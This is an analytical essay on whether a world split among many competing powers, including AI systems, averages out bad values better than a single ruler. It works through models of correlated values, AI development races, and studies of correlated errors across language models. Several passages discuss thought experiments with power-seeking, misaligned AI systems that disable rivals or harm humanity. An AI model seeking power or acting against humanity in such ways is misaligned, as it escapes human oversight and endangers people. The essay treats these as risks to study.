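# Correlated values among competing powers and the limits of diversification

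## Why might many powers be safer than one?

Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether humanity would be safer under one ruling power or many. Part of the case for many is statistical. If several independent powers divide the future among them, and nobody can tell in advance which will have good values, the good and the bad should roughly average out, making a thoroughly terrible outcome unlikely. Investors spread their money over many companies for the same reason, but this doesn't protect them from a crash in which all the shares fall together. Critics of the statistical case suspect that competition creates a similar shared risk by pushing all the powers towards the same harsh values.

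The usual word for a single ruling power is "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. A singleton can contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

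In a multipolar world, several independent powers last and none can rule the rest, as in today's system of states. Scholars of international relations reserve the word "multipolar" for three or more centres of power, but as the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021) notes, some writers use it for any world without a single centre. This report uses the looser sense, since even two powers provide a little averaging. People disagree about which kind of world to expect. Bostrom thought an eventual singleton more likely than not. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how much of the future fanatics might control, cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that puts the chance of a multipolar world after transformative AI at 74%.

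Some of these writers worry most about the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, or "s-risk". *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies these risks by cause. An agential s-risk is the risk that agents deliberately create such suffering, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for vengeance. For example, a regime that despised a religious minority might use advanced technology to torment its members without end. An incidental s-risk involves suffering that is a by-product of pursuing another goal. Factory farming follows this pattern, though on too small a scale to meet Baumann's definition, because the animals' misery is a by-product of producing cheap meat. A natural s-risk involves suffering that no powerful agent brings about, such as that of wild animals.

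### A tenth of the power or a tenth of a chance

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives the clearest version of the averaging argument, which they apply to artificial superintelligence. They suppose that each new AI system has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large population of systems survives and their values are independent, the law of large numbers implies that about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the large population.

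If each of *n* equal and independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the aligned share is 10% on average, whatever *n* is. Its standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*), or 30 percentage points for one system, 9.5 for ten and 3 for a hundred. The chance that no system is aligned is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 90% for one system, 35% for ten and about 0.003% for a hundred.

None of this shows that the large population is better, because a guaranteed tenth of the power and a 10% chance of all of it have the same expected size. The guaranteed tenth is preferable only if a tenth of the power is worth more than a tenth as much as all of it. The draft gives two reasons to think so. Humanity may survive so long as a critical mass of systems is on its side, even if they are a minority. And where most systems are not on its side, humanity may still find a place in some coalition, as small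 states do. These are decent reasons if the goal is survival, which does not take much of the universe. They are weaker if the goal is to put every galaxy to its best use, since the last tenth then matters about as much as the first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many powers to one. They warn that many powers can fight long, inconclusive wars, and that humanity might die as a "civilian casualty" even if many systems are aligned. They accept that if lasting conflict is probable enough, a one-time gamble on a single ruler could be safer. A footnote includes extreme suffering among the threats that could change which option is safer.

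The reservation deserves more weight than the draft gives it. Most of the draft uses models of whether one AI system could disable the rest before they defend themselves, and those models assume that the systems will not settle a conflict by bargaining. The draft justifies this assumption on the grounds that rivals have private information and reason to misrepresent it, and that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. But when several powers survive in these models, they often remain enemies after a failed attack or a successful defence. Their hostility might not lead to open fighting, because in the models a completed defence stops every later attack. Even so, it is a poor basis for hoping that persistent conflict will be rare. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) likewise treats conflict as one of the main ways a world of many AI systems could fail, with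 commitment problems among the factors behind it.

The draft seems never to have become a published paper. The Center for AI Safety, whose fellowship produced the draft, lists it on its *Simon Goldstein* page without a journal, though the page names a journal for another paper by the same pair. Goldstein (2025) returned to conflict in an article for *AI and Society*, this time using a bargaining model, but the article is about war between AI and humanity and does not revise the argument for many powers.

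### The same argument for cruel powers

A power can fail to share humanity's values without wishing anyone harm, so the argument needs restating for agential suffering risk. Here, a cruel power is one that would deliberately create suffering on a vast scale if it had the means. Purely as an illustration, we can reuse the 10% from the thought experiment and assume that each power has that chance of being cruel, independently of the others, and has an equal share of the world.

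| Number of powers | Chance that cruel powers hold at least 90% of the world | Chance that at least one power is cruel | Average share in cruel hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | about 1 in 110 million | 65% | 10% |

As the number of powers grows, the chance that cruel powers control nearly everything falls sharply. If the assumptions held, this protection would be enormous. The last column stays constant, however, because averaging narrows the spread of outcomes without changing the mean. Partial catastrophes therefore replace the near-total ones that disappear from the second column. With ten powers, the world is more likely than not to contain some cruelty.

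If suffering grows in proportion to the share held by cruel powers, someone who wants to minimise expected suffering has no reason to prefer ten powers to one in this table. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* recommends concentrating on the worst plausible outcomes because that looks like the most effective way to reduce expected suffering. Here, having ten powers makes the worst outcomes rarer but leaves expected suffering unchanged.

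A separate debate concerns how much of all expected suffering lies in the extreme cases. Tobias Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) suggests studying this across possible end states of civilisation, which differ partly in how powerful various values are. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* warns that even when extreme events are unusually common, a few sources need not account for most of the total. Either way, shifting suffering from extreme cases to moderate ones without reducing the total is no gain for someone who counts only the total.

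The spread matters if a wholly cruel world would be more than ten times as bad as one that is a tenth cruel. Bostrom's remarks on the dangers of a singleton give a reason to think it would be. When one state among many goes bad, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may invade or overtake it, and better societies may inspire reform. Under a singleton, there are no other societies to escape to, intervene or set an example. If outsiders do restrain cruel powers in this way, then adding powers lowers expected suffering as well as the spread. However, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to doubt that outsiders would rescue a cruel regime's victims. Future technology may favour defenders so heavily that weak regimes can hold off strong ones, as North Korea does today with an economy of about $30 billion, and strong states may not care enough to intervene.

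Some moral views give weight to the spread of possible outcomes itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one view that people have a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for others, whatever they think about the value of different lives or populations. Its guide also reports a common intuition that each further miserable life is as bad as the one before, while further happy lives add less and less. For someone with that intuition, averaging helps only with happy lives. A sure share of a good future is worth more than a gamble on all of it, while the expected misery is the same either way.

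The table favours a single ruler for anyone who finds the existence of even one cruel power intolerable, since that risk is 10% with one power and 65% with ten. This view deserves to be taken seriously because, as the essay on fanaticism points out, fanatics with only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. Even a small share in the table could therefore involve more suffering than any atrocity in history.

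### What has to be true for averaging to work

The protection in the table depends on the powers having independent values. If one factor determines the values of all ten, the chance that cruel powers hold nearly everything goes back to 1 in 10. Real cases will mostly lie somewhere between, and a simple formula gives the remaining protection based on the correlation between the powers' values. AI systems show how easily a common factor can arise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe that a more varied population of systems might be harder to align by any one method. Conversely, similar systems aligned by a single method will tend to succeed or fail together. Variety makes the systems' values more independent, but it may also make each system less likely to have good values.

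Averaging also requires the powers to have comparable shares. Suppose there are ten powers, but one holds 91% of the world and the other nine hold 1% each. Cruel powers then hold at least 90% exactly when the largest power is cruel, which is again a chance of 1 in 10. The values of the nine small powers don't affect that chance. Counting powers can therefore badly overstate the protection.

The table also assumes that adding rivals does not change how likely each one is to be cruel, since it keeps that chance at 10% in every row. But ten powers may compete harder than two, and a lone ruler need not compete at all. Suppose competition raises the chance of cruelty from 10% for a lone ruler to 30% for each of ten powers. If their values are still independent, the chance that cruel powers hold at least nine tenths of the world is only about 1 in 7,000. Averaging therefore still makes a near-total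 catastrophe very unlikely, but the average share of the world in cruel hands triples. Someone who judges the two worlds by expected suffering would have been indifferent between them when the chance was 10% in both, but should now prefer the single ruler.

According to the convergence arguments, arms races, war, or population growth up to the limit of resources push rivals towards the same harsh values. This pressure would undermine the assumption that the powers' values are independent, because it falls on every power at once. It would also undermine the assumption that values stay the same however many rivals there are, because it comes from having rivals. The arguments mostly don't affect the assumption that the powers hold comparable shares, although a war that one side wins outright would undermine that too. Whether convergence is bad depends on where it leads. If competition rewarded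 openness and the ability to form alliances, the powers would still become more alike, but the loss of averaging would be welcome.

It also matters which values converge. An agent's terminal values are what it wants for its own sake, and its instrumental values are what it wants as a means to something else. In their thought experiment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein stipulate that every AI system seeks power. The systems therefore share an instrumental value, but their terminal values can still differ enough that a tenth of them are friends of humanity and the rest are not. So if we find that all rivals build weapons, spy and hoard resources, we learn rather little about what any of them would do if it were safe.

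Convergence on terminal values would be a larger change. Bostrom counts it as a route to a singleton, because if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same goals, those cultures and their common values would together make up a single agency in his broad sense. However, two powers that each value their own expansion above everything have terminal values of the same form but remain enemies, because each wants the territory for itself. They do not form a single agency, though their subjects might fare equally badly under either.

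Instrumental and terminal values that lead to suffering differ largely in what happens after the contest ends. A government that tortures prisoners for information has no use for torture once the war is over and the information is worthless, but a government that hates the prisoners can continue for as long as its technology allows. This is partly why *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* focuses on terminal preferences. The more control a civilisation has over its surroundings, the more its outcomes depend on what its powerful agents want. But instrumental cruelty can also be deliberate. Baumann's agential risks include threats, in which one side in an escalating conflict commits to bringing about the worst outcome it can unless the other yields, and a power could carry out such a threat without valuing suffering at all.

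## How much protection is left when the powers' values are correlated?

A simple model shows how quickly averaging protects less as the powers' values become correlated. Each of *N* powers gets a score, with higher scores for better values. Each score has variance σ², which measures how uncertain we are about it, and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. If the powers hold equal shares of the world, the overall outcome is the average of their scores.

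The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With *N* powers there are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ]

As *N* grows, 1/*N* approaches zero and the variance falls toward ρσ², so adding more powers cannot reduce it below that level. For ten powers with a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 times that of a single power. If the ten were independent, it would be 0.1 times.

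It is often easier to think in terms of the effective number of powers, meaning the number of independent, equal powers that would give the same variance. For equal shares this is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The ten powers in the example therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many powers join them, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation | 2 powers count as | 10 powers count as | 100 powers count as | Ceiling |
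|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice by looking at two powers, but it removes nearly half the protection of a group of ten and more than nine tenths of the protection of a group of a hundred.

Correlations can also be negative if rivals define themselves against one another, and averaging then works better than it does for independent powers. But in a large group the average correlation can't be very negative, because two powers that both oppose a third tend to resemble each other. Among ten powers, it cannot fall below −1/9.

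Unequal shares also reduce the effective number of powers. If independent powers hold different shares of the world, the variance of the outcome is σ² times the sum of the squared shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the three powers count as 1/0.38, or 2.6, equal ones. The ten powers in the earlier example, where one holds 91% of the world and the other nine hold 1% each, count as 1.2. Correlation reduces the effective number further, so with a correlation of 0.5, the three powers drop from 2.6 to about 1.4.

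### A cause that acts on every power at once

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a study of how to combine AI models, represents equal correlations by treating each member's result as a mixture of one random factor that all members share and another that is its own. ρ is the portion of the variance that comes from the shared factor. Averaging the results cancels the separate factors against each other but leaves the shared factor unchanged.

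For rival powers, the shared factor could be competition. A power is harsh, as the term is used here, if it puts winning above the welfare of anyone in its way. If each of ten powers has a 10% chance of being harsh and their values are independent, the chance that all ten are harsh is one in ten billion.

Now suppose the 10% includes a 5% chance that competition makes every power harsh. In the other 95% of cases, each power independently has about a 5.3% chance of being harsh, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all ten are harsh is now about 5%, because all ten are very unlikely to turn out harsh independently. With a thousand powers it would still be 5%. A single ruler would be harsh 10% of the time, so dividing the world among any number of powers can at most halve the risk that everyone lives under a harsh power.

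In this example, any two powers are both harsh in 5.26% of cases, compared with 1% if they were independent. Dividing the difference by 0.09, the variance of a yes-or-no event with a 10% chance, gives a correlation of about 0.47. By the formula, the ten powers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Even this overstates the protection, because all ten are harsh 5% of the time, while two independent powers would both be harsh only 1% of the time.

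The effective number describes the spread of outcomes, and two worlds with the same spread can have quite different chances of disaster. Suppose competition works by degrees, so that every power faces the same unknown chance *p* of turning harsh, which is usually tiny but occasionally close to 1. If the probability density of *p* is (1/9)*p*^(−8/9), each power's overall chance of being harsh is still 10% and the correlation is still 0.47. But the chance that all *N* powers are harsh is now 1/(1 + 9*N*), which is 1.1% for ten powers and 0.1% for a hundred.

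Adding powers makes it less likely that all of them are harsh, because a large enough group usually includes at least one that isn't. It helps less against a near-total disaster. The chance that at least nine tenths of the powers are harsh is 2.3% with ten powers and levels off at about 1.2% as the number grows. The value of extra powers therefore depends heavily on whether competition leaves individual powers any room to resist, and on whether a few that resist would make much difference to everyone else.

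### Correlated values and worse values

In both examples each power keeps its 10% chance of being harsh, so the average share of the world controlled by harsh powers stays at 10%. The table compares the on-or-off common cause with the other way competition could do damage, by raising each power's chance of being harsh to 30% while leaving their values independent.

| Ten powers | Average share in harsh hands | Chance that all are harsh | Chance that at least one is harsh |
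|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% each | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Common cause, 10% each | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| Independent, 30% each | 30% | about 1 in 170,000 | 97% |

Someone who wants above all to avoid a wholly harsh world should fear the common cause far more than the higher average. But if suffering grows in proportion to the harsh powers' share, only the higher average should worry someone who wants to minimise expected suffering. The last column shows that correlation makes it *less* likely that any harsh power exists, because it concentrates harsh powers in the same worlds. Someone who finds even one such power intolerable therefore has reason to welcome correlated values, as long as the average stays the same.

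A small model shows how selection by competition could cause both kinds of damage. In it, a power's score is (1 − *s*)*Z* + *sC*. *Z* stands for whatever is peculiar to that power, such as its history and leaders, and is independent across powers. *C* is the score of the values that competition rewards, and it is the same for all powers. *s* runs from 0, where competition has no influence on values, to 1, where it determines them completely.

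The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about any one power into two parts. In this model, the part that would remain if we knew *C* is (1 − *s*)² times the variance of *Z*, and the part that comes from not knowing *C* is *s*² times the variance of *C*. Two powers share only the second part, so the correlation between them is that part divided by the total.

If *Z* and *C* each have a variance of 1, the average of ten powers has a variance of 0.1 without selection. With *s* at 0.5, the correlation between powers is 0.5 and the variance of the average is 0.28. With *s* at 0.9, the correlation is 0.99 and the variance is 0.81, close to the variance of 1 for a single power with no competition. The powers then differ so little that anyone who learned the values of one could predict those of the other nine. But before seeing any of them, we would still be very unsure of their values,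 because we would not know what the contest was going to reward.

Our uncertainty about *C* therefore matters a great deal. If we became certain that competition rewards harshness, the variance of *C* would drop to zero and, for any *s* below 1, so would the correlation. By the formula, ten powers would then count as a full ten. They would also be mostly harsh, because the average score in this model is a blend of the averages of *Z* and *C*, and *C* is bad. A low correlation does not by itself mean we are safe, and someone already convinced that competition breeds harshness should worry about the average instead. The correlation is a worry for people who can't tell whether competition breeds harshness or something better.

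### Four routes to sameness, and the example of the banks

Rivals can come to have similar values through a common origin, as when several states inherit the religion and laws of one empire. They can imitate whichever of them seems to be doing best. They can respond separately to the same pressure, such as the threat of attack. Competition can also select among them, so that the survivors are alike even though none of them changed its values. Selection weakens averaging in two ways, because it leaves fewer powers and those that remain are more alike. A common origin comes before the rivalry, and its effect may fade if the powers drift apart. The other three causes should grow stronger as the competition does.

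Financial firms before the 2008 crisis are a well-documented case of imitation and shared pressure. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, Haldane (2009) described how firms that each tried to spread their risks ended up looking the same. Savings cooperatives turned into commercial banks, commercial banks moved into investment banking, and investment banks built hedge funds, all in pursuit of the highest returns. International banking rules added to the similarity by leading firms to manage their risks with similar models.

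Haldane found that the average correlation between the returns of global banks, large complex financial institutions, insurers and hedge funds stayed above 0.9 from 2004 to 2007. At a correlation of 0.9, four sectors count as 1.1 independent ones. The average correlation between different hedge-fund strategies rose from roughly zero at the turn of the century to about 0.35 by 2008. At 0.35, no number of strategies can count as more than three independent ones. In the financial crisis, 23 of the largest European and American banks lost at least 90% of their market value.

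Spreading risk can make a joint collapse more likely. Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another lends only to shipping firms. Each set of loans has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one, independently of the other set, and either kind of loss causes a bank that holds the whole set to fail. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail together.

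If the banks now swap half their loans, a moderate loss on one set no longer causes either to fail, though a severe loss does, and so do moderate losses on both sets at once. Each bank's chance of failure falls to 4.6%. But the banks now hold identical loans, so whenever one fails the other does too, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, derives this trade-off formally. If a system-wide crisis brings costs beyond those of the individual failures, the best amount of diversification for each bank can be very low.

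Powers could fall into the same trap by adopting each other's most successful institutions. Each adoption would make the adopter safer and the group more uniform. The parallel is limited because banks shared the ultimate aim of profit from the start, and only their methods converged. Part of the high correlation in their returns must also reflect a boom that raised returns for all of them.

### How alike are today's AI models?

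Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's version of the averaging argument treats each new AI system as a separate draw with a 10% chance of being aligned. Nobody can check that premise directly for superintelligent systems, because they do not exist yet. But researchers have measured how far existing models from different developers make the same mistakes, give similar answers to open-ended requests and favour the same values.

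*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It left out right answers because two good models will agree on most of those even if they have nothing else in common. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Unrelated human test-takers would probably show some of this agreement too, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

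The same study simulates a job market in which rejection by every firm is analogous to all the powers turning out harsh. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 firms. In the simulation, around 20% were. Some of those rejections were justified, because a badly qualified applicant should fail everywhere, but the result shows how little protection many decision-makers can add when they judge alike.

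Models also seem to become more similar as they become more capable. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for chance agreement, which is high among accurate models. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible, so it is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

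Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors on 1,000 items had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could raise that number to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number slightly, to 1.9. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on tasks of this kind, so people's errors are also correlated, but less than the models' are.

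If failures of alignment were as correlated as these errors, a hundred AI systems would count as only 2.5 independent ones. The aligned share would still be 10% on average, but its standard deviation would be 19 percentage points, instead of the 3 points it would be if failures were independent. Humanity could then no longer rely on having roughly a tenth of the systems on its side, and its position would be much closer to a gamble on a single system than the number of systems suggests.

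Other tests had similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) polled five models about software packages and estimated that together they were worth 1.6 independent models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the 90.5% that the best model got alone.

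The study that best separates correlation from a shifted average is by Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged the answers of teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. The expected squared error of a team of *N* is

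μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*

Here μ is the model's overall bias, *A* is the variance of the error shared by all its answers to a given question, and *B* is the variance of the error that differs from one answer to the next. Averaging the answers reduces *B* but leaves μ and *A* unchanged.

*B* was small. In the typical model, *A* made up 91% of the variance, and the error of a team of thirty was only 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Mixing different models did not solve the problem. At the correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between different models, thirty answers are worth only 1.65 independent ones. The models also shared an overall bias towards overestimates, so pooling all 15 did not reduce it.

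Their data have the same structure as the model of selection. Once the question was fixed, the team members' remaining errors were uncorrelated, so an observer who looked at one question at a time would have called them independent. But a question would mislead all the members in the same direction, and nobody knew in advance which direction that would be, much as we may not know what competition will reward.

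These results are strong evidence against assuming that different AI models are independent in general, but weaker evidence about their values. A badly worded question can mislead every model, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell how much of the shared error came from similar training text and how much from the questions. But a flaw in a training method that most developers use could plausibly spoil the values of many systems at once, just as a gap in common training data spoils many systems' answers.

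Studies of open-ended writing come closer to measuring taste and judgement, but their results are harder to interpret. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, repeating each request 50 times per model. They scored the similarity of the answers with a standard tool that turns text into numerical vectors and compares them. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a product description of a phone case, models from a Chinese and an American company both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

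For scale, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, even if they share nothing else. They took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range between models is therefore about what we would expect if the models had different ideas. Pairs in the original study still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did, which suggests some excess repetition. But that figure comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence about whether rival models converge.

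There are also no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of their models' metaphors for time included a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers and gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. So the evidence that models resemble one another in open-ended writing is much weaker than the evidence that their errors are correlated.

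The most direct measurement of values also gave the most extreme result. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit, about matters such as careers, money and marriage. For each dilemma, the models chose among courses of action that expressed different values from a standard list of ten, including power, security and benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, and the resulting profiles had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 Americans who did a shorter version, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

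The 0.99 figure should not be used as ρ in the effective-number formula, because it measures how closely two profiles match across ten values, whereas ρ measures whether two powers tend to turn out good or bad together across the ways the future might go. The contrast with people is also smaller than it looks. A typical model's profile rests on thousands of answers and a person's on about a hundred, so chance alone scatters the human profiles more. People gave the same answer to repeated questions only 69% of the time. The average human profile matched the models' at 0.99, so the models had apparently converged on something close to the average person's priorities, a fairly benign result.

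Developers' choices leave some differences between models' values. Companies often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models and found that those built on Meta's Llama favoured words to do with agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words to do with communion, meaning warmth and connection to others. The gap persisted when the later training was identical, and the paper traced it to the underlying models. Systems can therefore share leanings or differ in them depending on which underlying models they were built on.

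Later training can also change the values a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this training narrowed the range of values each model expressed and shifted the average in directions that varied between models. A shift in the same direction across all the models would have been a clear example of a common cause.

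All of these measurements depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences shift substantially when the task changes, for example from writing a news article to writing a video script, and far less when a researcher rewords the question. Models that give the same advice about a troubled marriage might still behave differently in a struggle for power, or even more alike if the struggle placed them all in the same situation.

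## Do arms races make rivals alike?

An arms race can make rivals behave alike whatever their values. Scholars of international relations explain this with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In the simplest version, two powers, A and B, each choose whether to arm. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B arms |
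|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by restraining. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by restraining. Arming is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both restrained.

These payoffs fit very different powers. An aggressive state might value being the only armed power because it could then conquer its neighbour, and a peaceful one because it would never have to fear invasion. Even a state that wants no advantage over anyone may arm. Suppose A instead values mutual restraint at 4 and being armed alone at 3. If *p* is the chance that B shows restraint, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from arming. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half, so A will arm whenever it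 thinks B is more likely than not to arm.

We therefore learn little about a power's values from the fact that it has armed. Suppose that 10% of powers are aggressive and always arm, and that fear leads 90% of the peaceful ones to arm as well. A power that arms then has an 11% chance of being aggressive, barely above the initial 10%. Two such powers could act alike most of the time even if their values were independent.

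### What AI developers trade away in a race

An arms race can reduce safety as well as cost money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

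A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when another parameter, μ, is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when μ is small.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With *e* at 0.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

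| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and much more so when cutting corners helps a team win. The exception is the middle row, where each team knows only its own capability. There, five teams are safer than two if capability matters enough, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

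The model holds the teams' values fixed. Their enmity affects how much safety they give up, so the model describes how hostile values can make a race worse, but not whether a race makes values more hostile. It still counts against the averaging argument, because each new competitor usually makes the others more reckless, and the disaster they risk would extend beyond one power's share of the world.

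Later work supports the finding about the number of racers, though most of the recent models have only two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The two-racer models show that a race is not always inevitable. In *Racing to the Precipice* the teams choose once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) two firms can respond to each other as they go, while a threshold for safe capabilities rises steadily. When the danger is moderate, two outcomes are stable. Either both firms race, or the leader stops at some distance above the threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Greater danger, more patience and faster safety progress all favour pausing, but a race remains possible even when safety progresses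 at close to the firms' top speed.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. In its model, a race has an 85% chance of ending safely. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If two evenly matched countries both observe a moratorium, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that breaks the moratorium can expect at most 0.85, even if it is sure to win. So if *W* is below 0.3, neither country should want to break it. The case for racing depends on winning being worth much more than coming second.

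These models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that when firms can pause in response to each other, hidden capabilities make pausing harder to sustain. A likely reason is that a firm that can't see its rival's capabilities can't tell whether the rival has stopped.

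Experiments suggest that competitors in the same race can behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one. If each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when an always-unsafe company has less than about a 51.5% chance of losing everything. When that chance is between about 51.5% and 92%, mutual safety is also stable. Players turned to the unsafe option when they fell behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play similar races and found that they adopted extreme policies, while people varied more. A race between AI systems might therefore produce more uniform conduct than one between people.

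### Copying the most successful state

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic account of why competition makes states alike. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that because no world government protects states, those that fail to do what works for others put themselves in danger. States therefore copy the military innovations of the most capable state, until the main contenders' weapons and even their strategies look much the same. But he thought states' aims could range from bare survival to ruling the world. If agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy without an inherent disadvantage, as the strategy-stealing assumption holds, such imitation could go on indefinitely without changing what anyone ultimately wants.

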